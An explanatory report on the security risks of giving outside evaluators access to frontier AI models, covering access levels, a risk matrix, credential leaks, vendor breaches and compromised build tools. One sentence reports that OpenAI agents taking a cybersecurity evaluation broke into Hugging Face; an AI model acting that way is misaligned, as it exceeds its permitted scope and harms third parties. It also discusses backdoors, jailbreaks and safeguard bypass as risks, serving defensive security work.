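# Security risks of giving third parties access to AI models for evaluation

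## What outside evaluators are given, and what could go wrong

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation separate from the developer tests an AI model. Such tests cover what the model can do (such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network), how it tends to behave, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers bring in outside testers, some before a model's release and some after. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out duties under the AI Act, commits companies that sign it to giving independent testers enough access, information and time.

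To test a model, outside evaluators need access that the developer would otherwise keep to itself, ranging from a login to an unreleased system to a view of the model's inner workings. Thieves want the same access, so outside testing could open new ways to steal credentials, copy a model or tamper with one. Access seems to add risk, by an amount that depends on what the developer hands over and how, though this still has to be tested against the evidence. An evaluator who only sends questions to a model on the developer's machines holds little that could be stolen, while one who keeps a copy on its own disks holds the whole model.

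The outsiders also do different jobs. A third-party evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, tests a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, often using non-public documents. The two jobs overlap, and many writers use the terms loosely. A scanning service inspects code, software packages or model files for flaws, usually automatically. Its staff don't need to interact with the model, but its tools may run inside the customer's systems, where they could reach the customer's keys.

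### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation starts with a contract, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and OpenAI reviews and approves their work before publication. The developer may share secrets before testing begins, such as a model's existence and release date.

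A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and an architecture that fixes how they combine. Anyone who has both can run the model and alter it. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and offer an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to the model and receive its answers. The evaluator gets an account and a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder act as a user, so a thief who obtains it can get the same answers as the evaluator. Security engineers limit the damage by applying least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the permissions its task requires. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a version of this in which a proxy checks a token on every request to a model, and researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission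 to use.

The evaluator also needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and scores what it does. A harness usually depends on a lot of code written by other people. On GitHub, the largest site for shared code, a build pipeline (often called "CI", for continuous integration) can test, scan, build and publish the software each time somebody changes it. The pipeline uses actions, which are reusable steps often written by outsiders, and a scanning tool may be one of them. The evaluator can specify an action's version by commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code, or by version tag, a name that the action's owner, or someone who has broken into the owner's account, can move to different code. A pipeline that uses a tag runs whatever code the tag points to that day, and that code may be able to reach the pipeline's credentials.

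During the runs, the evaluator may have access to much more than a customer would. OpenAI lists early checkpoints (snapshots of a model taken during development), models with fewer safeguards, and in some cases the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Where needed, OpenAI also agrees to zero data retention, meaning it does not keep what the evaluator sends. This keeps the evaluator's test questions out of training data, but it also leaves the developer with fewer records to examine if somebody misuses the account.

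Transcripts of the evaluation runs are themselves sensitive because they can show how an unreleased model reasons or which tricks defeat its filters. METR lets only the researchers working on an evaluation generate or read its transcripts. METR also refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename and makes a secret copy of its own agent and analysis code for each evaluation of such a model.

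The developer then reviews the report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information on how they use and monitor AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. Finally, when access ends, someone has to revoke the keys, close the accounts and deal with the stored transcripts. This step is the easiest to forget, because nothing stops working if nobody does it.

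In a post about two of its own security incidents, METR (2026) ranks what it holds by sensitivity. Published material ranks lowest, followed by keys to public models and unpublished results about them, then keys and outputs for private models, hidden chains of thought and models without their usual safeguards. Commercial and technical secrets rank highest, such as architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. The most sensitive thing an evaluator holds may therefore be a document or a conversation, which securing API keys does not protect.

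### Three levels of access

Developers, evaluators and regulators have lacked shared terms for how much access an evaluator gets. Under the Code of Practice, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels, AL1 to AL3, each including the one before. The paper separates access to the model from information about the model and from the time allowed.

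| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries and outputs; training checkpoints; versions without harmlessness training; chain of thought; safety filters on or off | System prompt and tools; topics included in and excluded from training data; design and performance of safeguards; assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over sampling; log-probabilities; responses of the safety filters | Tool configurations and run-time settings; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
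| AL3, white-box | Activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to the safety filters | Detailed contents of datasets; design of agent software; full internal test reports; filter thresholds and safety datasets | More than 20 business days |

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. Sampling is how a model picks its next word or word-piece. Logits are the raw scores the model gives to the candidates, and log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities calculated from those scores. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Gradients measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the result, and a loss function defines the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

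The levels describe how deeply evaluators can access the model, which is only a rough guide to danger. Even AL1 includes versions of the model that will answer harmful requests and the ability to turn the filters off. METR would treat a key to such a model as a sensitive credential. A stolen AL1 key could therefore lead to more immediate harm than a stolen file of log-probabilities from an ordinary chatbot.

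Deeper levels of access mainly add the risk that someone could work out how the model is built. Log-probabilities can reveal details of its size and architecture, and activations and gradients give more information to anyone trying to copy it. Charnock and colleagues nonetheless judge that developers could provide AL2 access today and manage the remaining risk through controlled interfaces, legal agreements and measures that other industries use for inspections. They argue this by analogy and offer no trial of all these measures together. They reported that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each, which is less time than even AL1 calls for.

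### Why evaluators ask for more than queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. A single dangerous answer proves that a failure exists, but a thousand safe answers prove much less, because evaluators can't test every possible input and tend to search where their habits lead them. Some failures, such as a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, are very hard to find by querying the model. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. And an evaluator who sees only outputs cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

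An evaluator with access to the model's internals has other tools. Gradients show which changes to an input push the model towards failure, which guides the evaluator's search. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training had only hidden. Casper and colleagues also give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Queries that find no difference show only that the model was consistent in the cases tested. But if no classifier can recover the user's politics from the model's internal representations, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not tailor its answers to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading such representations are imperfect.

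There is a reasonable case for limiting many audits to queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this black-box access as the necessary minimum, and points out that it works on any kind of model, tests the system as it behaves in use, and carries fewer of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more access, as do Casper and colleagues, who say that audits should go deeper when people want more scrutiny.

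Casper and colleagues' most useful idea for security is what they call de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model's internals but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison of techniques, this arrangement allows every test of the model that full white-box access allows. If engineers can build it, evaluators can test as deeply as they want without developers giving up the weights, which they most fear losing. The paper describes designing such interfaces as an open research problem, partly because a clever user could reconstruct the weights from some outputs that look harmless.

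By 2026 the debate had shifted from access to a model's internals to access to the company developing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint comes too late, because a model may do serious harm while the developer is still using it internally, and because much of the risk lies in the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo Research has a stake in this argument, since it has been working to become such an evaluator. (Several of its staff were also among Casper's co-authors.) In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with four "embedded" assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six inside the company for four months with scoped access, and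 Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive.

Embedding evaluators in the developer's building changes the security problem. They don't need to take a copy of the weights home, but they will learn a great deal by reading and talking. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who serve several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that employees already do this, and may do it more, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. Neither paper gives figures.

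### The RUSI taskforce's map of the risks

The fullest public attempt to connect kinds of access with kinds of harm comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops held between October and December 2025. They define seven categories of risk:

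- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, either by exfiltration of the weights or by training an imitation on the model's outputs.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone changes the model itself, for example by poisoning its training data or planting a backdoor, and the change affects every later user.
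- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards with crafted inputs, and the model stays as it was.
- Accidental exposure: sensitive material gets out through an error, with no attacker involved.
- Credential compromise: an attacker obtains an evaluator's keys or passwords.
- Access persistence: an account keeps working after the evaluation has ended, and someone exploits it.

An eighth heading, weaponisation, covers what an attacker might then do with the model's abilities. Hurel and colleagues rate these risks for each type of access an evaluator might have. "Read" access to internals means looking at weights or activations, and "write" access means changing them. Configuration covers system prompts and settings. Environment and scaffolding means the tools, network connections and API credentials around the model, and compute means the servers it runs on. Their Access–Risk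 Matrix is below, with a dash where they saw no applicable risk.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Med | Low | – | High | Med | Low | Med | Med |
| Internals, read | High | Med | – | Med | Med | High | Med | – |
| Internals, write | Med | – | High | High | High | Med | Med | High |
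| Configuration | – | – | Low | Med | – | Med | Med | Med |
| Training data | – | High | Med | Low | Med | High | Med | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Med | Low | Med | Low | High | Med | – |
| Environment and scaffolding | – | – | – | Med | – | – | – | High |
| Compute | Med | Low | Med | Low | Med | Med | High | High |

"High" means that the type of access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means that its contribution is indirect or limited. The ratings describe how far a type of access enables an attack, not how likely anyone is to try it or how much damage it would do. For example, query access is rated "high" for jailbreaks, but many evaluators are given that access in order to find them.

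Hurel and colleagues draw four patterns from the matrix. Every type of access carries some risk, including queries. Write access to the internals is the most dangerous, because it lets an intruder change the model's behaviour directly. Stolen credentials and lingering accounts make the other threats worse in every type of evaluation, so managing and withdrawing access should be central to any defence. Data about a model can also help an attacker who has no access to the model itself, since training data helps with reconstruction and evaluation results reveal weak spots. They recommend controls ranging from hardware-isolated enclaves to credentials that expire automatically.

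The first two patterns are sound on general grounds and don't depend on the individual cells, which deserve some caution. The row for environment and scaffolding includes API credentials but has no rating for credential compromise, which another table in the same paper lists as a risk for that type of access. Hurel and colleagues name queries and evaluation data as the lowest-risk types overall, but the configuration row is the only one without a "high" rating. They also adapt the three access levels from Charnock and colleagues. They move raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2, and their AL3 lists the weights themselves, where Charnock's lists activations, gradients and logits. Two people who agree on "AL3" access could therefore disagree about whether it includes a copy of the model.

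Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, and they call their ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. Google supported the project, and staff of frontier developers took part in the workshops. Most of the real cases Hurel and colleagues cite did not involve evaluation, such as the indictment of a former Google employee for theft of trade secrets and a criminals' chatbot built on an openly available model. The closest case to outside evaluation is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Because the researchers had the weights, a leak was enough for Meta to lose control of them permanently.

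The matrix also has no baseline for the risk that already exists from public access. Any paying customer can query a released model and try to imitate it from the answers, so an evaluator with ordinary query access adds almost nothing to that risk. The added risk comes from access that customers do not get: unreleased versions, models without safeguards, internal data, and generous usage limits.

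### Outsiders, mistakes and the model itself

Harm can come from a hostile outsider, an honest mistake, or the model under test. Hurel and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, though their first category also includes insiders who abuse their position. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For example, vetting an evaluator's staff does little to protect against a misconfigured server, and a non-disclosure agreement doesn't restrict what a model does.

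In practice, attacks and mistakes combine. A mistake makes an attacker's job much easier, and is only a near miss if no attacker is there to exploit it. In March 2026 an attacker stole a key to public models from METR and used up credits worth about $600,000, after a researcher put the key on a personal cloud machine whose login check had silently failed. In May, while attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models were probing its systems, METR found that a flaw in a public tool could have exposed a database of unpublished data, which accidentally included some sensitive model outputs. METR believes that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

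The model itself is the newest of the three sources of risk. Hurel and colleagues mention misbehaviour by the model but focus on human agency, and their matrix has no column for model misbehaviour. In July 2026, seven months after their last workshop, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

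## Leaked credentials and misused vendor access

Credentials are easier to leak than anything else a developer gives an evaluator. A key is a short string of text, a copy works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice that someone else has one until the extra use shows up on a bill. Many leaks begin with a mistake rather than a break-in, such as when a programmer pastes a key into a script and later publishes the script without removing it. Evaluators have many chances to make this mistake because they write many scripts that call models and often publish their code so that others can check the results.

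The main measurements of such leaks cover programmers in general and AI companies, not evaluators. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) was the first large study of keys in public code on GitHub. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) studied container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Evaluators often use containers to give a model an isolated machine to work on. Newer figures come from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which covers public GitHub, and Wiz's *Exposure Report* (2025), which covers leading AI companies. Both companies sell security tools, so they benefit when readers find the numbers alarming.

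| Study | Where they looked | How they found secrets | Result | Did they test the keys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meli and colleagues | Public GitHub: new files over nearly six months, plus a snapshot of 3.4 million projects | Recognisable key formats, then filters for fakes | 201,642 different secrets, in over 100,000 projects | No |
| Dahlmanns and colleagues | 337,171 container images, from Docker Hub and from private registries open to the internet | Recognisable formats, then filters for test and example keys | 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets, in 8.5% of images | Not the API secrets; they looked for servers using the private keys |
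| GitGuardian (vendor) | Public changes to code on GitHub in 2025, 1.94 billion in all | Recognisable formats, plus machine learning for passwords and other secrets without one | 28.65 million new secrets, 1.28 million of them for AI services | Some types |
| Wiz (vendor) | Companies on the Forbes AI 50 list that use GitHub, and their staff's public code | Search of old versions, deleted copies and logs | Verified leaks at 65% of companies | Yes |

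### How often programmers publish their keys

Some services issue keys in a recognisable format, so Meli and colleagues could search for them. They wrote search patterns for 15 kinds of API key and four kinds of private cryptographic key, and ran them on a stream of newly published files and a snapshot of older projects. They discarded any string that looked made up, either because it contained an English word or a run such as "ABCD", or because its entropy (a measure of how random a string looks) was far from the average for its type. Only about 1% of the matches failed these checks. The stream of new files alone yielded a median of nearly 1,800 different candidate keys a day.

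The researchers also examined 240 of the matches by hand and estimated that 89% of the whole collection was sensitive, meaning that the owners had published it by accident, which put them at risk. Their total is a minimum because they searched only GitHub and left out passwords, which have no fixed format. Projects that leaked keys differed only slightly from a random sample in how active they and their contributors were, which suggests that experience offered little protection. One leak appeared to contain cloud keys for a website used by millions of American college applicants, and Meli and colleagues thought a contractor might have published them.

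The same mistake is harder to notice in container images. An image's creator can copy a key into it without realizing it, because Docker, the most widely used container software, offers no easy way to see which files have been included. Dahlmanns and colleagues found secrets in 8.5% of the images they studied. That figure applies to their sample rather than to all images, since they found most of the images through chosen search terms, some of them about industrial devices, and took one image from each project. Most of the secrets were cryptographic keys of the kind that servers use to prove their identity. About 6% were API secrets, the kind an evaluator would hold.

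GitGuardian's yearly count of secrets leaked in public code grew from 11 million in 2021 to almost 29 million in 2025, with a 34% rise in the last year. Programmers published 43% more changes to public code in 2025, so the number of secrets per change fell by about 6%. The rise that year therefore reflects more code being published rather than greater carelessness, although GitGuardian presents it as a problem that is getting worse faster.

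Leaked keys for AI services increased faster than the amount of code. GitGuardian counted 81% more of them than in 2024. Some of that rise may come from better detection, because the company added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services. Leaked keys for Weights & Biases, a service that researchers use to record training runs and evaluations, rose by 114%.

Wiz searched for leaked credentials at companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of private companies that runs from Anthropic to much smaller firms, leaving out the few with no presence on GitHub. It looked in places that ordinary scanners tend to miss, including deleted copies of projects and employees' personal pages. One company, which Wiz does not name, had leaked a token that gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face. Keys leaked by the company's employees also exposed the training data for many private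 models.

The 65% figure includes any company that leaked even one working key of any kind, and Wiz gives neither the exact number of companies it scanned nor a comparison with other industries. Still, the survey is good evidence that AI developers leak keys even when no outside evaluators are involved. Outside testing adds more key holders, any of whom could also leak a key.

### Which leaked keys still work

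A string that looks like a key may not grant access to anything. It may be an example from a manual, it may have expired or been revoked, or it may work only with a second secret. The most common match in the container study, found 291,949 times, was a sample key from Amazon's documentation. Dahlmanns and colleagues started with about 6.2 million matches for cloud services and were left with 2,920 plausible secrets after discarding repeats, examples and patterns too vague to trust.

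Testing whether a leaked key works means using somebody else's account without permission. Neither academic team was willing to do this, and Meli and colleagues pointed out that even a harmless test could cost the owner money. They use "valid" to mean only that a key has the right form, whereas GitGuardian uses it to mean that the key worked. Dahlmanns and colleagues were able to check private cryptographic keys without using them. Each private key has a matching public key that a server sends to anyone who connects, so they scanned the internet for servers whose public keys matched the leaked private ones. They found 740 of the leaked keys in use, on 275,269 machines.

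A fairly small share of keys worked in the samples for which GitGuardian reports this figure. About 9% of the secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, worked when GitGuardian found them. On company code servers and container registries left open to the internet, the shares were 12% and 15%, respectively. The true shares may be higher, because GitGuardian has no automatic test for many kinds of secret.

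In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked. This percentage excludes credentials that leaked in 2022 but were not confirmed as working, a distinction that GitGuardian's headline blurs. GitGuardian puts the share still working at 66% for 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. If these groups are comparable, most owners who revoke a leaked key do so within the first year, and keys not revoked by then may keep working indefinitely.

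Meli and colleagues saw a similar pattern over a much shorter time. About 6% of the secrets they tracked disappeared from GitHub within an hour, 12% within a day and 19% within 16 days, which left 81% still public. Removing a key from a file usually left it exposed, because GitHub keeps earlier versions and none of the owners whose projects the researchers checked had erased the version that contained the key. To make the key useless, the owners would have had to revoke it.

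A count of leaked keys gives each one the same weight, whatever it opens. GitGuardian rates about 10% of working keys as low-impact, for example because they open only a test system. Evaluators may hold only a few keys, but one of them may open an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

### When a supplier holds everyone's keys

Most of the leaks in these studies started with one person's mistake, but a supplier that works for many clients can lose all of their keys at once. GitGuardian linked 1,834 serious leaks to developers at 13 consulting firms, and noted that it can be hard to tell which client a leaked key belongs to. In October 2025 a criminal group copied 570 gigabytes of data from a server that Red Hat, a software company, used for its consulting work. The files included clients' keys and network details, and the breach affected about 800 organisations. GitGuardian reports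 the attackers' claim that they used the keys to enter clients' systems, but does not confirm it.

Braintrust, whose platform companies use to test and monitor their own AI products, had a breach of this kind in May 2026. It holds the keys its customers use to access AI developers' models. Third-party evaluators like METR also hold such keys, though Braintrust isn't one of them. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, the company learned on May 4 that intruders had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts and had probably gained access to customers' keys. It locked the account, replaced its own internal secrets and wrote to customers the next day. It asked all of them to rotate their keys, which means issuing new ones and cancelling the old.

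Braintrust confirmed that the breach had affected one customer. Three others had reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI services, which Braintrust was still investigating when Paganini (2026) quoted its notice in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*. Braintrust asked its other customers to rotate their keys as a precaution. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that several well-known technology companies had probably stored keys with Braintrust. His guess about who was exposed is not evidence that anyone misused those companies' keys. Neither SecurityWeek nor Paganini reports any theft of weights or access to unreleased models.

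The known harm was therefore small, but the possible harm was large, because a single cloud account led to the keys of many companies. Blasco, who has a product to sell, argued that every evaluation or monitoring tool a company adopts becomes a store of credentials, and that attackers now treat such stores as prime targets. His description fits what happened, and it also fits an evaluator that keeps several developers' keys in one place.

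Jumps in usage are also an unreliable sign of a stolen key. They reveal a thief who wants free computing, like the one who used up METR's credits in March 2026, but someone who stole a key to ask a few careful questions of an unreleased model would barely change the totals.

### Outsiders in Claude Mythos Preview

An outsider may not need to steal a key if someone with legitimate access lets them in. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic did not want to release it to the public. Bloomberg then reported that a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

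*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of how the group gained access to the model. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group combined that person's access with a guess about where Anthropic had put the model, based on information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training data. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* likewise describes the misuse of a contractor's access rather than a flaw in software. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg also reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when the story appeared.

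Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found no evidence that the activity went beyond the vendor's systems or affected Anthropic's own. The investigation was still open in late April.

No one has shown that this breach happened at a safety evaluator. Anthropic did not name the vendor, and Jungco quotes the *Financial Review*, which noted that AI companies often use contractors to test models but that it was unclear which one was involved. Still, an evaluator could lose control of access in the same way. If Bloomberg's report is right, the breach required only one worker's legitimate account and some knowledge of how Anthropic named or placed its systems. Anthropic or the vendor could have stopped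 it by applying least privilege to that worker's account. Using a password manager or scanning code for leaked keys would not have helped.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have breached the model, but offered no evidence. His point about numbers is sound, since the chance of a leak rises with the number of people who have access.

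### Ten key holders and a two-week key

Suppose that ten people each hold their own key to a model, and that each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The 2% is an assumption. The studies above count secrets, projects, images and companies, and none of them gives a yearly rate per key holder. If the leaks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks a key is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.82. The chance that at least one key leaks is therefore

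1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

With 50 holders, the chance of losing at least one key is 64%, and with 1,000 it is nearly 100%. A developer who shares access widely should expect to lose a key eventually, however careful each person is, and should plan how to respond.

The risk from a leaked key depends heavily on how long the key works. If a key leaks on the day the developer issues it and nobody notices, a thief can use a one-year key for 365 days but a two-week key for only 14, so the shorter lifetime cuts the exposed time by a factor of about 26. The ratio is the same if keys leak at random times, when a one-year key has an average of about 183 days left and a two-week key has 7.

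Short-lived keys do not by themselves make leaks rarer. If the ten people get a new key every two weeks all year, the chance of at least one leak during the year is still 18%, and it could be higher if they copy each new key by hand. If the evaluation ends after two weeks and nobody gets another key, the chance falls to about 0.8% at the same yearly rate, because there is less time for a leak.

A short key lifetime also won't stop a thief who acts quickly. Meli and colleagues found that newly published text appeared in GitHub's search results after a median of 20 seconds, so anyone watching for keys could find one almost immediately and have nearly the full two weeks to use it. Short lifetimes are most useful against leaks that nobody notices, which seem to be the majority. A spending limit does more to stop a thief from running up a large bill in a few days.

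The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. If all ten people store their keys on one platform, which has its own 2% yearly chance of a break-in, the chance of losing at least one key rises only slightly, from 18% to 20%. But the chance of losing all ten at once rises to 2%, compared with about one in a hundred million billion (0.02¹⁰) if the leaks were independent. Braintrust's customers faced this kind of risk. People who run the same software face a similar one, because an attacker who poisons one tool can steal keys from all of them, as happened to users of the security scanner Trivy in March 2026.

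Storing the keys in one place can still be the better choice. If a well-run vault replaced the ten separate 2% risks with a single 2% risk, the chance of losing any key would fall from 18% to 2%. But losing all ten keys would be much worse than losing one, so the vault has to be much harder to break into than any of the places it replaces.

### Making a lost key worth less

Developers and evaluators can start by limiting the scope of each key, meaning what it allows its holder to do, so that a thief gets less from a leaked one. An evaluator needs a key that reaches one model for one project, and rarely needs it to list other models, read other people's records or create new keys. Wiz found keys belonging to LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, that allowed their holders to manage the company's account and list its members. If the Hugging Face token that opened 1,000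 private models had been limited to one, the same mistake would have exposed only that model.

Each evaluator, and preferably each person, should have a separate key. Dahlmanns and colleagues point out that a service can only accept or revoke a shared key for everyone at once, so cancelling it also shuts out honest users. This gives people a reason to delay cancelling it. Separate keys also let the developer see whose access a thief is using. A developer that has promised not to keep an evaluator's questions can still record the key used for each request and the time, though it should agree on this with the evaluator beforehand.

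Identity-based login is even better because the evaluator has no long-lived key to lose. The developer decides in advance which of the evaluator's programs may connect. When one of them starts, the system that runs it issues a signed statement identifying it. The developer's login service checks the signature and returns a short-lived token, lasting perhaps an hour. The program requests a new token when it needs one, so nobody has to paste a key into a script. GitGuardian recommends this approach and names SPIFFE, an open standard for such statements, and SPIRE, free software that implements it. The evaluator's staff can similarly log in through their employer's account system, so anyone who leaves loses access to the developer's model the same day.

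The method does not stop hostile code inside an approved program from using the program's token until the token expires, or an employee who is entitled to log in from letting friends use the session. Both organisations also have to set up and maintain the system, which is a lot of work for a small evaluator that needs access for only a week. In that case, an ordinary key with a narrow scope and a fixed end date may be more realistic.

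When a key leaks, the owner has to revoke every copy of the access it gave, which is hard. GitGuardian analysed data that attackers had gathered from about 6,900 machines in a campaign known as Shai-Hulud 2, and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Owners also hesitate to cancel a key because they may not know what will stop working. GitGuardian (2026) describes in a blog post how the maker of the scanner Trivy replaced its credentials after a first break-in but missed some, which the attackers used to get back in less than three weeks later.

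A careful owner keeps a list of keys that records who holds each one, what it opens and which systems use it. After a key leaks, the owner issues a replacement, switches the affected systems to it, cancels the old key and tries it to confirm that it no longer works. The owner also has to search for copies outside code. GitGuardian found that 28% of the incidents it recorded inside companies came entirely from chat, ticketing and similar tools, where people paste keys while hurrying to fix something.

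Outsiders also need a way to report leaked keys, since they will often find them before the evaluator does. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn companies either never reached them or got no reply. A monitored address for security reports costs an evaluator almost nothing.

Hurel and colleagues treat access that outlasts an evaluation, such as an unused account left open, as a risk of its own. In GitGuardian's customer data, 60% of the flagged breaches of good practice were secrets overdue for replacement, which suggests that such lingering access is common. Because people easily forget to close accounts, developers should set an end date when they open one, so that access stops unless the evaluator asks for more time.

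## Compromised build tools and security scanners

Even an evaluator that stores its keys carefully can lose them to a compromised program that it chooses to run. Build pipelines need keys to test and publish software, and they also run a lot of code written by outsiders. In March 2026 an attacker planted credential-stealing code in Trivy, a free tool that many organisations use to check their software for known security flaws, and stole keys from some of the people who ran it.

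### How one step can reach every key in a pipeline

On GitHub, a programmer describes a pipeline in a file called a workflow. A workflow contains one or more jobs, each a list of steps that can be plain commands or actions. The steps in a job run in order on the same machine, usually a temporary one that GitHub supplies. Suppose an evaluator has a job that fetches the code of its harness, scans it for flaws, runs a short test against a developer's model and publishes the new version. The test needs a key to the model, and publishing needs a key to the site that distributes the software. The scanner needs neither key, but all four steps share one machine and run with administrator rights, so a compromised scanner may be able to find both.

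GitHub also gives each job a token that lets the job's steps read or change the project. The project's owner can limit what the token allows, but the limits apply to the whole job. *Granite* (2025) presents a tool that sets separate limits for each step.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) measured how many outsiders could reach secrets in this way. Programmers had deliberately passed secrets to about 4,500 outside actions. About 5,700 others could read secrets that nobody had passed to them, because they ran in a job that used those secrets for something else. GitHub had verified the creators of only 53 of these 5,700. GitHub told the researchers that it had designed the system this way and planned to restrict the access later.

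A security scanner is a particularly good place to hide code that steals keys. Many teams scan every change before publishing, so a compromised scanner runs often and before release. Scanners have to read the whole project and may contact outside servers for an updated list of known flaws, so neither activity looks suspicious. Programmers also tend to trust tools they installed for security. Compromising one popular scanner gives an attacker a way into many otherwise unrelated organisations.

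An attacker had compromised a similar tool in 2021, Codecov's software for measuring how much of a program its tests cover. The attacker altered a script that Codecov's customers ran in their pipelines so that it sent the attacker the credentials it found there. This went on for about two months, until a customer noticed that the script did not match its published fingerprint.

### How many projects trust movable tags

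Koishybayev and colleagues did the first thorough study of these risks on GitHub. They collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 public repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history) and checked what each workflow could do and whose code it ran. Nearly all the repositories (99.7%) used an action from outside the project. GitHub had written many of the most popular actions, but 97% of repositories used at least one from a creator GitHub had not verified.

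The researchers also found that 99.8% of workflows had permission to change the project's code, though they judged that permission to read it should normally be enough. GitHub granted write permission by default at the time, so the figure mostly reflects how rarely people changed that setting. The sample excluded repositories whose workflows never updated the project or used GitHub's programming interface, so some of the remaining workflows may have needed write permission.

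GitHub advises programmers to pin each action to a commit hash. According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), GitHub's guidance describes this as the only way to make sure that an action cannot change. In 2022, only 1% of the about 600,000 references to third-party actions in the study used a hash. Another 79% used a version tag, and the other 20% named a branch, which points to whatever code the action's owner added last.

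Later studies found much the same. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) examined 382 workflows from active projects written in Java, Python or C++. About 71% did not state which permissions they needed, so they got whatever default the owner had set. Java projects used hashes most often, in 16% of workflows, and Python projects least often, in under 3%. AI researchers write much of their software in Python, so the Python figure is probably more relevant to evaluators.

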